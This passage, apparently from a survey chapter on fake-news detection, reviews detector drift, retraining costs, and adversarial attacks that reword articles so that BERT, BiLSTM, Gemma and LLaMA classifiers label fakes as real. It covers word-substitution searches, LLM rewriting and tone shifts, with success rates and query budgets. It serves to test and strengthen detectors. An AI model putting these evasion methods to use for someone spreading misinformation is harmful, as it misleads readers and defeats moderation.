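At ten minutes per item, human reviewers would need 33 hours to check the 198 flagged items in the example, and 99 hours to check 594. A precision of 50 per cent may be acceptable for a newsroom that wants a shortlist, since half of its checks would turn up a fake instead of one in 100. The same precision would be hard to defend for automatic removal. *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that platforms at the time relied heavily on manual work to avoid false positives.

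### What retraining achieves and what it costs

Detectors can be retrained to keep up with these shifts. Horne and colleagues retrained their random forest every week. After 38 weeks, its AUC for unreliable publishers was up to 0.08 higher than that of the version they had trained only once, which made up for roughly the whole decline. Training on only the latest eight weeks of data worked nearly as well as training on all the data so far.

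So regular updating can keep a detector current, at least over ten months and for a fixed set of publishers. It took little labelling work because each new article inherited its publisher's label. But such labels describe the publisher rather than the article, and they do not exist for a website that nobody has rated yet. Publishers can also block the collection of their articles. When Horne and colleagues simulated unreliable publishers doing this, the detector's performance held steady for eight weeks and then fell sharply as the old examples dropped out of its memory.

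Labeling each article by whether it is true takes far more work. The collection that Horne and colleagues used grew by about 4,000 articles a week. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than 16 full-time fact-checkers. A developer could check a random sample, but if one article in 100 is fake, a sample of 500 would contain only about five fakes. Checking only the articles that the detector flags would find more, but it would not reveal the kinds of fake that the detector misses.

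A detector may also need many new examples after a large change. In MegaFake, the F1 of one transformer rose from about 0.65 with 1,000 training items to over 0.90 with 20,000. Wang and colleagues could produce that many because they labelled each article according to the instruction they gave the language model, so nobody had to check the articles.

Readers' reports are a possible compromise. *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* uses them to label new articles, and finds that these labels stay about equally reliable over time, while detection from the articles' text gets worse. But readers can only report a story after it has begun to spread.

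Evidence from related fields also suggests that retraining slows the decline but does not stop it. *DRIFT* (2026) studied programs that detect domain names generated by malicious software. Those trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but deteriorated within one or two years, so yearly retraining brought short-lived gains at best. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) studied fraud detection on data in which about 3 per cent of cases were fraudulent. The detector was weak from the start because fraud was rare, and without retraining its F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. The best retrained version reached 0.22 in the last period.

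## Small edits that change the detector's answer

An author can reword an article until the detector labels it real, even if retraining keeps the detector up to date with the news. Researchers test for this weakness by making small edits to a text and checking whether the detector's answer changes.

### The definition and the types of attack

Let x be an item, y its correct label and f the detector, so that f(x) is the label the detector outputs. An attack program turns x into an altered version, x*. This is an adversarial example if

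f(x*) ≠ f(x), while the correct label of x* is still y.

Running the detector shows whether its answer has changed, but someone has to judge from the text's meaning whether the correct label has stayed the same. Most experiments replace that judgement with a calculation, in which the altered text x* counts as valid if its measured similarity to the original x stays above some minimum. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter standard, under which people should give the altered text the same label as the original, agree that it means the same, and find it natural and grammatical.

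In an untargeted attack, any change in the detector's answer counts as a success, even a change from wrong to right. A targeted attack aims for one particular answer. In the BODEGA benchmark, Przybyła and colleagues start targeted attacks only from non-credible items that the detector has labelled correctly, and count a success only when the label becomes "credible", which is the result a publisher of fake news would want.

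Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate which words affect the answer most. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Probabilities in those outputs help the attacker a great deal, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 shows that an edit has helped, whereas a label alone stays "fake" until an edit changes it. Many attack programs need the probability. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a test of detectors that check claims against evidence, used a specially trained substitute detector to run older attacks without the real one's probabilities. BODEGA uses an intermediate setting, which Przybyła and colleagues call grey-box, in which the attacker gets probabilities, a general description of the network and the training data, but not the parameters.

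### How the search works

An article of 400 words with ten possible replacements for each word has 11^400 possible versions, a number with 417 digits, so no program can test them all. A greedy search instead keeps the best single change it can find and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler, the program that Jin and colleagues introduced, does this in two stages. First it removes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far their removal lowers the probability of the current label. Then it takes the top-ranked word and tries synonyms that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence close to its original meaning. If a synonym changes the detector's answer, the search ends. Otherwise the program keeps the synonym that lowered the probability most and moves to the next word. For the 400-word article, this takes at most 400 + 4,000 = 4,400 queries, or texts submitted to the detector.

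Much of TextFooler's effect comes from ranking words by how much the classifier's answer depends on them and replacing the few that matter most. On short movie reviews, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent.

Other programs make different kinds of change:

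- **BERT-ATTACK** is also greedy, but it has the language model BERT propose words that fit the gap. The proposals suit the context but need not be synonyms.
- **DeepWordBug** works on characters. It adds, drops, replaces or reorders letters in influential words.
- **Genetic** attacks keep a whole population of altered texts and combine the most promising ones. They can find combinations that a greedy search misses, but they need many more queries.
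- **SCPN** paraphrases whole sentences. It makes about a dozen versions without using the detector's probabilities as a guide.

### What one word did to a BiLSTM

Przybyła and colleagues give an example from their BiLSTM, which classifies single sentences as propaganda or not. One sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to describe the Trump administration as firm towards Russia. The network correctly labelled it propaganda, with a probability of 94.76 per cent. After trying 26 variants, BERT-ATTACK reversed the label by changing only "Despite" to "Given", and the network gave a probability of 54.65 per cent that the sentence was not propaganda.

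Log-odds show the size of the effect better than percentages do. They are the natural logarithm of the probability of "propaganda" divided by the probability of "no propaganda":

before: ln(0.9476 / 0.0524) = 2.90

after: ln(0.4535 / 0.5465) = −0.19

In a network with two labels, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores that enter the softmax function. A one-word edit changed this difference by about 3.1, which cut the odds of "propaganda" by a factor of 22, from about 18 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1.

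The new word changes the meaning only slightly, by turning a concession into a reason. The loaded word "hysteria", presumably one reason for the propaganda label, is still there. "Despite" may have had more influence because it came first, and the backward half of a BiLSTM reads the first word last. The answer was not hard to change, even though the detector had given it a probability of 95 per cent.

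### The BODEGA experiments

BODEGA has four tasks, each with about 400 items to attack. The detectors predict whether a news article comes from a hyperpartisan publisher, whether a sentence contains a propaganda technique, whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim, and whether a Twitter thread starts from a rumour. For each task, Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four detectors, each in a targeted and an untargeted version, for a total of 256 experiments.

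They rate each altered text with a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the detector's answer changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character changes to the length of the longer text.

The propaganda sentence has 131 characters, and turning "despite" into "given" takes six character changes, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131 = 0.95. With an assumed semantic similarity of 0.80, the score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the detector's answer had not changed, the score would be 0. An attack's result is the average score over all items, so an average of 0.5 could mean that the attack changed every answer with fairly visible edits, or half the answers with almost invisible ones.

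For the news articles, the table shows the share of answers that each untargeted attack changed, with the average number of queries and the score for the BiLSTM:

| Attack | What it changes | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 7B | Queries (BiLSTM) | Score (BiLSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | Words, proposed by BERT | 98% | 96% | 75% | 488 | 0.64 |
| BAE | Words, replaced or added | 77% | 60% | 42% | 489 | 0.48 |
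| Genetic | Words, by combining versions | 94% | 86% | 61% | 2,029 | 0.44 |
| PWWS | Words, from a synonym dictionary | 93% | 82% | 60% | 2,045 | 0.44 |
| TextFooler | Words with similar vectors | 94% | 92% | 51% | 544 | 0.43 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 53% | 29% | 18% | 396 | 0.41 |
| SememePSO | Words, by a swarm search | 42% | 34% | 29% | 314 | 0.21 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences | 94% | 92% | 73% | 12 | 0.00 |

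BERT-ATTACK changed nearly all of the BiLSTM's answers while altering about 1 per cent of the characters. SCPN changed almost as many with only 12 queries, but its output had a character similarity of 0.02 and a semantic similarity of 0.08 to the originals. It had replaced the articles with different text, so the share of changed answers is not enough to judge an attack. DeepWordBug made the least visible edits but failed on nearly half of the articles.

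Results also depend on text length. The next table gives BERT-ATTACK's untargeted results, averaged over all four detectors. The lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), which uses the same data.

| Task | Average length | Answers changed | Queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 709 words | 90% | 910 | 0.56 |
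| Propaganda sentences | 24 words | 72% | 76 | 0.46 |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 83% | 153 | 0.57 |
| Rumour threads | 320 words | 62% | 860 | 0.25 |

Longer texts need more queries because the program has more words to rank and replace. Another attack did better only on propaganda sentences, where the genetic attack scored 0.49 but needed 887 queries per sentence. Rumour threads were the hardest to attack, possibly because a thread has many posts, each with its own clues.

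### Larger models and attacks

The BiLSTM is the smallest of the four detectors and was the easiest to attack. Each cell below gives the detector's F1 on unaltered items, then the score of the best targeted attack on it. A higher attack score means the detector is more vulnerable.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
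| Propaganda sentences | 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.53 |
| Claims with evidence | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.52 |
| Rumour threads | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27 per cent more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from claims with evidence, the task with the widest gap, where attacks scored 0.52 against Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. On news articles, the larger Gemma model was much harder to attack than BERT. The results therefore support only the conclusion that a larger and more accurate model is not reliably harder to fool, though it may be for whole articles.

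The effect also depends on the kind of edit. In the targeted attacks on claims with evidence, DeepWordBug, which alters letters, changed 64 per cent of the BiLSTM's answers, 27 per cent of BERT's and 3 per cent of Gemma 7B's. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, changed 85, 62 and 80 per cent respectively. Gemma probably handles altered letters better than the BiLSTM because its enormous training text included many misspellings, but this would not help when the replacements are ordinary words.

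An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether the attack is targeted. DeepWordBug changed 24 per cent of the BiLSTM's answers on rumour threads when a change in either direction counted. When it attacked only rumours that the network had correctly flagged, it made the network miss 91 per cent of them, with 154 queries each. Hiding a rumour was evidently much easier than getting an ordinary thread flagged.

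### Other tests on fake news

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on a Kaggle collection of real and fake articles. It reduced the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 94.0 to 16.4 per cent, and that of BERT from 97.8 to 19.3 per cent. The fake-news detectors still did better under attack than classifiers for other tasks. On movie reviews, business reviews and news topics, the accuracy of the same type of LSTM fell to between 0.3 and 3.8 per cent.

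This is a low standard of resistance, since guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. But TextFooler had to replace 10.1 per cent of the words, or roughly 89 words in an article of average length, and make 3,343 queries per article. For one set of movie reviews, it needed only about 11 word changes and 666 queries per review.

Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make the detectors label a real article fake, and much harder to make them label a fake article real. The answers they still got right after the attack were therefore probably mostly on fake articles. If half the articles were fake and all the correct answers after the attack were on fakes, the LSTM would still have caught about a third of the fakes. The attack was thus less effective at getting fake articles past the detector than the overall accuracy suggests. The reverse was true for BODEGA's rumour threads, so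 the easier direction seems to depend on the data.

Jin and colleagues report that all three of their fake-news detectors were 99.9 per cent accurate on the full test set of about 2,000 articles, which allows only about two errors. Yet the LSTM made 60 errors on the 1,000 articles they drew from that set for the attack, before they changed any words. These figures cannot both be true of the same network on the same texts. The LSTM's exact accuracy before the attack is therefore uncertain, but the fall to 16.4 per cent is far too large for this to affect the conclusion.

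Most of the edits worked only on the network TextFooler had used to find them. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the altered movie reviews that had fooled the LSTM, it still labelled 87.9 per cent correctly. An attacker who has to find edits using a substitute detector may therefore fool the real one much less often, at least if the two networks differ in design.

*How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (Koenders, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared nine attacks on about 40 false statements. Two of the three detectors were transformers, RoBERTa and BERTweet. The third used Flair, which produces word vectors with recurrent networks that read text one character at a time. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate was 72 per cent against BERTweet, 68 per cent against RoBERTa and 55 per cent against Flair, or 65 per cent overall.

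The gap was widest for DeepWordBug, which changed about 90 per cent of each transformer's correct answers but only a third of Flair's. This may be because Flair reads characters instead of word pieces, and a word with one wrong letter keeps most of its characters. Flair was also the least accurate detector, with an F1 of 0.71 compared with about 0.83 for the others, and 40 statements are too few to measure small differences. Still, the result suggests that the BODEGA network is weak against misspellings partly because of how it splits text into tokens and how little text it was trained on, not only because it is recurrent.

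Koenders and colleagues admit that people would notice many of the edits. One altered headline announced the death of the "Hollywood Action Star" Christelle Chan. This edit changed the claim itself, so a different answer from the detector is not necessarily a mistake.

### The 2024 shared task and its human check

Six teams competed to produce the best adversarial examples at the 2024 CheckThat! evaluation campaign, and *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The organisers used the four BODEGA tasks and added tweets about COVID-19. The teams attacked the BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained on attacked texts, a defence discussed in a later section.

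The teams easily beat the older attacks. On news articles, the team TextTrojaners changed all of the BiLSTM's answers and scored 0.91, compared with 0.64 for BERT-ATTACK. It needed 937 queries per article, and 4,328 to do the same to BERT. The team TurQUaz also changed all of the BiLSTM's answers on news, with only 68 queries per article, but scored 0.62. Averaged over all tasks and detectors, the team OpenFact scored highest with 0.75. TextTrojaners scored 0.71, and SINAI came last with 0.35.

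Human judges then nearly reversed the ranking. For each team, they compared 100 successfully altered texts with the originals and decided whether the meaning had stayed the same. All the texts came from the attack on RoBERTa's answers about claims with evidence. The last column of the table multiplies the share of answers changed by the share of texts that kept their meaning, to estimate how often each team produced an edit that met both conditions of the definition.

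| Team | Main edits | Score | Answers changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Replaced, inserted and merged words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
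| TextTrojaners | Replaced and deleted words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The two teams with the highest scores produced the fewest valid adversarial examples. But three teams still succeeded in at least half of their attempts by the stricter standard, so the detector looks less weak after the human check, but still weak. The first two judges of each text agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a third settled their disagreements.

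Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, examined a sample of their edits to understand their team's poor result. About half introduced false information, such as changing a "professional athlete" to a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed the statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15 per cent fully kept the meaning.

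The reversed statements are the most serious problem for the score. The original claim about *Grease* is false and the altered one is true, so a detector that changes its answer is correct, but the score counts this as a successful attack. This can happen because the score measures meaning by comparing the claim and the evidence separately and averaging the two results. If the evidence is untouched and scores 1.0 while the altered claim scores 0.6, the average is still 0.8.

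### Whether altered news articles keep their meaning

Claims are an especially strict test because changing a single name or year can make them false, which is why the organisers chose them for the human check. An article of several hundred words can take more changes before it becomes false.

For BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 best-scoring edits that BERT-ATTACK made against the BiLSTM in each of four tasks. They judged that 66 of the 80 edited texts (82.5 per cent) kept their meaning well enough for the original label to apply. The edits changed the meaning too much in eight of the 20 rumour threads, five of the 20 claims, one of the 20 news articles and none of the 20 propaganda sentences.

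However, 13 of the 19 news articles that passed contained a change of meaning in some less important sentence. In one report about the Syrian war, "east Aleppo" had become "south Aleppo". The article's overall message was the same, and such an error would hardly bother somebody spreading a misleading article. But the same edit would add a false statement to an accurate report, which would be some justification for a different answer from a fake-news detector that judged truth. The 82.5 per cent is also probably optimistic, since it covers only the highest-scoring edits.

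Jin and colleagues asked people to label movie reviews before and after TextFooler altered them, and the labels agreed in 92 per cent of cases. They did not repeat this check for news, where TextFooler replaced about 89 words per article, so there is no direct evidence that the altered articles still read as the same story.

Readers can notice an edit even when it preserves the meaning. SINAI's look-alike characters preserved the meaning of 99 per cent of the claims, but the organisers point out that readers may distrust a text with oddly shaped letters.

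### Rewriting with language models

Language models can rephrase several words at once, which helps avoid the awkward results of replacing words one by one. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion used this idea in an attack called TREPAT. A language model with 1 to 9 billion parameters rewrites a passage, and the program splits the rewrite into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in". It then applies these changes to the original step by step, each time keeping the five versions that lower the detector's probability most. A simpler variant submits the rewritten passages as they are.

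They allowed only 50 queries per item. How realistic larger numbers are is a matter for a later section, but the limit made a great difference to the results. The table shows the share of the BiLSTM's answers that each attack changed:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, step by step | TREPAT, simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0% | 21% | 43% |
| Propaganda sentences | 48% | 55% | 75% |
| Claims with evidence | 33% | 58% | 79% |
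| Rumour threads | 6% | 21% | 29% |

BERT-ATTACK had changed 98 per cent of the BiLSTM's answers on news without a query limit, but with the limit it changed none. It needs about one query per word to rank the words of an article, so it ran out of queries before it could replace any. The simple variant of TREPAT changed 43 per cent of the BiLSTM's answers, 30 per cent of BERT's and 23 per cent of Gemma 7B's, which is the same order of detectors as in most of the BODEGA tests on news.

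Two linguists compared TREPAT's edits with those of the best older attack on 350 items, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the task. They found its language more natural in 59 per cent of cases for news articles but only 40 per cent for claims, where it tended to repeat information. Comparing two attacks does not measure how many of the edits would count as valid. Przybyła and colleagues also found that language models often softened crude or sensitive wording so much that the rewritten passage no longer suited the text.

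Attacks that replace single words have continued to improve. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends the TextTrojaners method so that it can also delete words, or skip a word when changing it is unnecessary. The paper reports success rates above 99 per cent on the BODEGA tasks against the BiLSTM, BERT and the RoBERTa model with defensive training, and says the altered texts stay similar to the originals. However, in a human check of TextTrojaners, 7 per cent of the altered claims kept their meaning, which is a reason to be cautious about similarity scores for this kind of attack.

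People may still be better than language models at rewriting text to fool a detector. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT, on truthful and deceptive statements instead of news. Human rewriting lowered its AUC from 0.86 to 0.59, close to the 0.5 that random scores would give, while rewriting by language models lowered it to 0.77.

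The language models failed to make truthful statements look deceptive, but ModernBERT caught only 9 per cent of the deceptive statements they rewrote. The AUC of 0.77 suggests that many of these had only fallen below the decision threshold, so a lower threshold would probably catch them again.

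## Tests that change the facts, the style or the comments

Besides changing its answer when the correct label has stayed the same, a detector can fail by keeping its answer after an edit has made a true report false. Testers can therefore make two demands of a detector f and a true report x:

- if x₁ is a version of x with a false statement in it, f(x₁) should be "fake";
- if x₂ states the same facts as x in a different tone, f(x₂) should equal f(x).

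Testers have to check both that a detector's output changes when the facts change and that it stays the same when only the tone changes. Either test alone is inadequate, because a program that labels everything real will pass the tone test, and one whose output changes with every edit will flag many changed facts.

### Changed facts

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* describes a test of the first demand on Fakebox, a ready-made detector that scores how closely an article's wording resembles professional news. Scores above 0.6 count as "impartial", scores below 0.4 as "biased" and the rest as "unsure". The researchers took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and tampered with them by hand in three ways:

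| Manipulation | Example | Effect on Fakebox's score |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted facts | 12 people injured in a shooting become 24 people killed | Fell by 0.0073 when "Apple" replaced "Walmart" throughout one article |
| Swapped subject and object | The police shoot a gangster; the gangster shoots a policeman | None |
| Invented causes | Two unrelated events become cause and effect | Two unrelated articles scored 0.72 and 0.77 separately and 0.86 when joined |

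The researchers say the second result occurs because a swap leaves the word frequencies unchanged. An LSTM also processes word order, so a swap would probably change its score, though not necessarily towards "fake". The third result is less convincing, because two true articles joined together contain no false statement until somebody adds the causal claim. The paper gives individual examples of Fakebox missing such changes but doesn't report how often this happens.

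Fakebox also did badly on unaltered articles. Its developer had reported an accuracy above 95 per cent, but on a public collection of 6,335 articles it classified about 53 per cent correctly. It labelled 1,477 of the 3,171 real articles biased and only 1,159 impartial. Many of the wrongly flagged articles contained words such as "terror", "prison" or "Trump", or did not follow journalistic style. Bahad and colleagues' first Kaggle set also has 6,335 articles and is probably the same collection. Their BiLSTM, trained on part of it, scored 91.1 per cent.

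In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) tested both demands on BERT and counted how often its label changed. They fine-tuned one copy on a two-class version of LIAR and another on a Kaggle collection of articles from the 2016 election. For the second test in the table, they swapped Democrats and Republicans at random and kept only true statements that the swap made false.

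| Edit | Example | Desired response | Labels changed, LIAR | Labels changed, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove "not" | "the source of hacked emails is not Russia" loses its "not" | Opposite label | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap politicians | Sarah Sanders replaces John Kerry in a headline about a coup in Turkey | "Fake" | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove strong adverbs | "totally broken" becomes "broken" | Same label | 0.0% | 0.9% |

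The Kaggle detector was 98.8 per cent accurate on unaltered articles, yet it kept its label for 99.7 per cent of the negated ones. It passed the adverb test, which a detector does by keeping its label, but Flores and Hao point out that the detectors hardly reacted to any of the edits. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the detectors ignore tone.

The LIAR detector changed its label more often, which Flores and Hao attribute to LIAR's more factual statements. But it was only 57.5 per cent accurate, hardly better than labelling every statement real, and a detector whose probabilities are mostly close to 0.5 can change its label after a small shift. In the politician test, its probability of "fake" rose by an average of 0.05, whereas a perfect detector's would have risen from 0 to 1.

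A detector can change a label correctly without having learned anything about politics. In the Kaggle detector, the words with the most extreme influence included names that occur only once or twice in the dataset, such as "Sanford", while "Trump" and "Obama" had an average influence near zero. Swapping in a rare name may change the label only because that name appeared in one class of training articles.

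The negation test is also flawed because Flores and Hao assume that an article and its negation should get opposite labels. A fabricated article rarely becomes true when a few of its sentences are reversed, although one such change can make a true article false. Their script also misses some sentences. A perfect detector would therefore change fewer than 100 per cent of its labels, though surely far more than 0.3 per cent.

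### What the text alone can reveal

A text-only detector can reasonably be expected to detect only some changed facts. Nothing in the text shows that the price of the games console was altered, for example. But a new casualty figure may contradict a later paragraph, and a swapped politician may contradict long-settled facts that BERT could have learned in pretraining.

Schuster and colleagues gave volunteers only the text of New York Times articles, some with two statements reversed, and highlighted the negations. The volunteers had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for the detector. They recognised 91 per cent of the untouched articles and 59 per cent of the altered ones. The highlighting helped them, but the articles evidently contained information that the detector did not use.

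The result was different when a language model called Grover extended CNN articles by answering a question about them. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, for example, Grover named an opponent of Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández, instead of Fernández herself. The detector scored an F1 of 0.71 at separating true answers from false ones. A volunteer given the same task scored 0.68, and another who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. The figures are rough because there was only one person in each condition, but the detector seems to have been limited more by a lack of outside information than by how well it analyzed the text.

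It is reasonable to expect a text-only detector to catch contradictions within an article, and perhaps claims that contradict well-known facts, but better training on the same kind of input could not enable it to detect a wrong price in this morning's news.

### Who wrote the text and whether it is true

Schuster and colleagues also trained the same type of detector to recognise machine-written text, which was much easier:

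| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detect a single machine-written sentence at the end of an article | 95% |
| Tell Grover's answers from human ones | 83% |
| Tell Grover's true answers from its false ones | 71% |

The detector's 71 per cent accuracy partly reflects answer length. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, so longer answers were more often false, and a program that used only length was right 56 per cent of the time. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

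Because authorship is easier to detect than truth, a detector may learn to use one as a substitute for the other. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten transformers on data in which half the fake articles came from ChatGPT and all the real ones from people. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the detectors on those too. For the large version of RoBERTa on celebrity news, the shares of correct answers were:

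| | Written by people | Written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81% | 24% |
| Fake | 78% | 99.9% |

RoBERTa flagged as fake about three-quarters of the accurate articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Across the two datasets, the ten detectors correctly labelled between 24 and 60 per cent of these articles. If a newspaper used a language model to polish accurate reports, such a detector could label them fake, and the newspaper could lose readers.

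The bias arose because every machine-written article in the training data was fake. This is the same kind of shortcut as the agency name in ISOT. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on such articles rose from 24 to 91 per cent, and the share of human-written fakes it caught rose from 78 to 84 per cent. The paper's title is therefore too general, since detectors trained on other data may treat machine-written text differently, and a language model can also be used to make a fake look real.

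### Fakes in the style of reputable outlets

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. They tested 13 detectors on political news (PolitiFact), celebrity news (GossipCop) and LUN, a collection whose fake class combines satire, hoaxes and propaganda. One of the detectors was a text-only version of dEFEND, a recurrent network with an attention mechanism. The table gives macro F1 out of 100 before and after the rewriting for four of the detectors, and for Wu and colleagues' own, SheepDog:

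| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND, text only | 82.6 → 70.4 | 70.7 → 66.4 | 80.9 → 61.8 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, no special training | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, no special training | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The recurrent network's score fell about as much as RoBERTa's on political news and much less on LUN, where it started slightly behind RoBERTa and finished nine points ahead. Wu and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models such as RoBERTa can be more prone to overfitting on style. The general-purpose language models mostly did worse still. Half the test articles were fake, so a program that gave every article the same label would score 33. LLaMA2 scored 25.8 on celebrity news, so it was wrong more often than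 right. LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5 are both old models now, and their results are weak evidence about current ones.

SheepDog is a RoBERTa detector with a different training method. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one in a lurid tone ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). The training program then minimises the sum of three losses:

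loss = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the usual cross-entropy on the original article. L_style measures how far the detector's probabilities for the two rewritten versions differ from those for the original, which penalizes the detector whenever tone alone changes its output. L_attr also trains the detector to predict which of four problems, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in a fake article.

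Nearly all of SheepDog's benefit comes from the rewritten articles. Without them, its F1 on the attacked LUN articles was 53.3, almost the same as for ordinary RoBERTa. Removing only the four problems lowered F1 by less than a point, to 84.8. SheepDog also did at least as well as the other detectors on unaltered articles.

SheepDog had an advantage in this test because GPT-3.5 wrote both the article versions used to train it and the attacks. Attacks written by a different model might contain different traces. The large gain on unaltered LUN articles is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute it to publishers that appear only in the test set, but they say they split LUN at random, which would normally put most publishers in both the training and test sets.

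The test also assumes that rewriting does not change the facts. Wu and colleagues checked this by using GPT-3.5 to extract the central claim from one version of an article and test whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 classed the claim as supported in 86 to 89 per cent of cases. However, the check covered sober rewrites made for training, not the attacks, and GPT-3.5 had also written the rewrites. Even a faithful rewrite can change how firmly an article asserts something. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 added "allegedly" to an accusation, which made the article more sober but also weakened its claim.

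Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, let a language model search for the rewriting instructions instead of fixing them in advance. After each round of training, the model receives the earlier instructions with a score for each:

score = |0.5 − AUC|

A low score means the instruction has reduced the detector to guessing. The model then generates new instructions that should score even lower. Park and colleagues avoid instructions that push the AUC far below 0.5, because an instruction that reverses the detector's answers may also have changed the content. They report that detectors trained on the resulting articles are more robust to rewriting than earlier ones.

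The amount of training data also mattered in their tests. On political news that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of four publishers, an ordinary detector had an AUC of 0.85 when trained on the full set of about 620 articles, but 0.61 when trained on a tenth of it.

### A change of tone

Imitating CNN changes vocabulary, structure and tone at once. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) asked a language model to change only the emotional tone of articles and keep every fact. They first made real articles negative and fake ones positive. On political news, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 and SheepDog's from 89.9 to 78.4. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had no special training for the task, fell only five points, from 72.7.

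When the researchers rewrote every article in all three tones, the results did not match their expectation that the detector would associate positive articles with truth and negative ones with falsehood. The table shows how LLaMA-3.1-8B's correct answers on celebrity news changed. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| New tone | Detected fakes that became "real" | Correctly labelled real stories that became "fake" |
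|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10% | 41% |
| Negative | 13% | 47% |
| Neutral | 48% | 13% |

The detector mostly classified neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake, whichever emotion they expressed. A publisher of fake news could therefore evade it more easily with a neutral tone than with a cheerful one. The pattern also affects honest writers, because the detector flagged nearly half the accurate stories it had previously passed once they were made to sound negative.

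Some of those flags may have been justified, because the rewriting sometimes made real stories partly false. An expert compared 30 rewritten political articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations. The result for neutral fakes is more reliable in this respect, although ten articles are too few to rule out occasional changes.

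SheepDog's training did not reliably protect it against a change of tone. Its F1 fell from 77.1 on the original celebrity news stories to 39.6 on neutral versions, where it labelled 93 per cent of the real stories fake. This is surprising, because its training includes neutral rewrites. Perhaps its detector learned to ignore only the particular neutral style that GPT-3.5 produced from Wu and colleagues' instructions.

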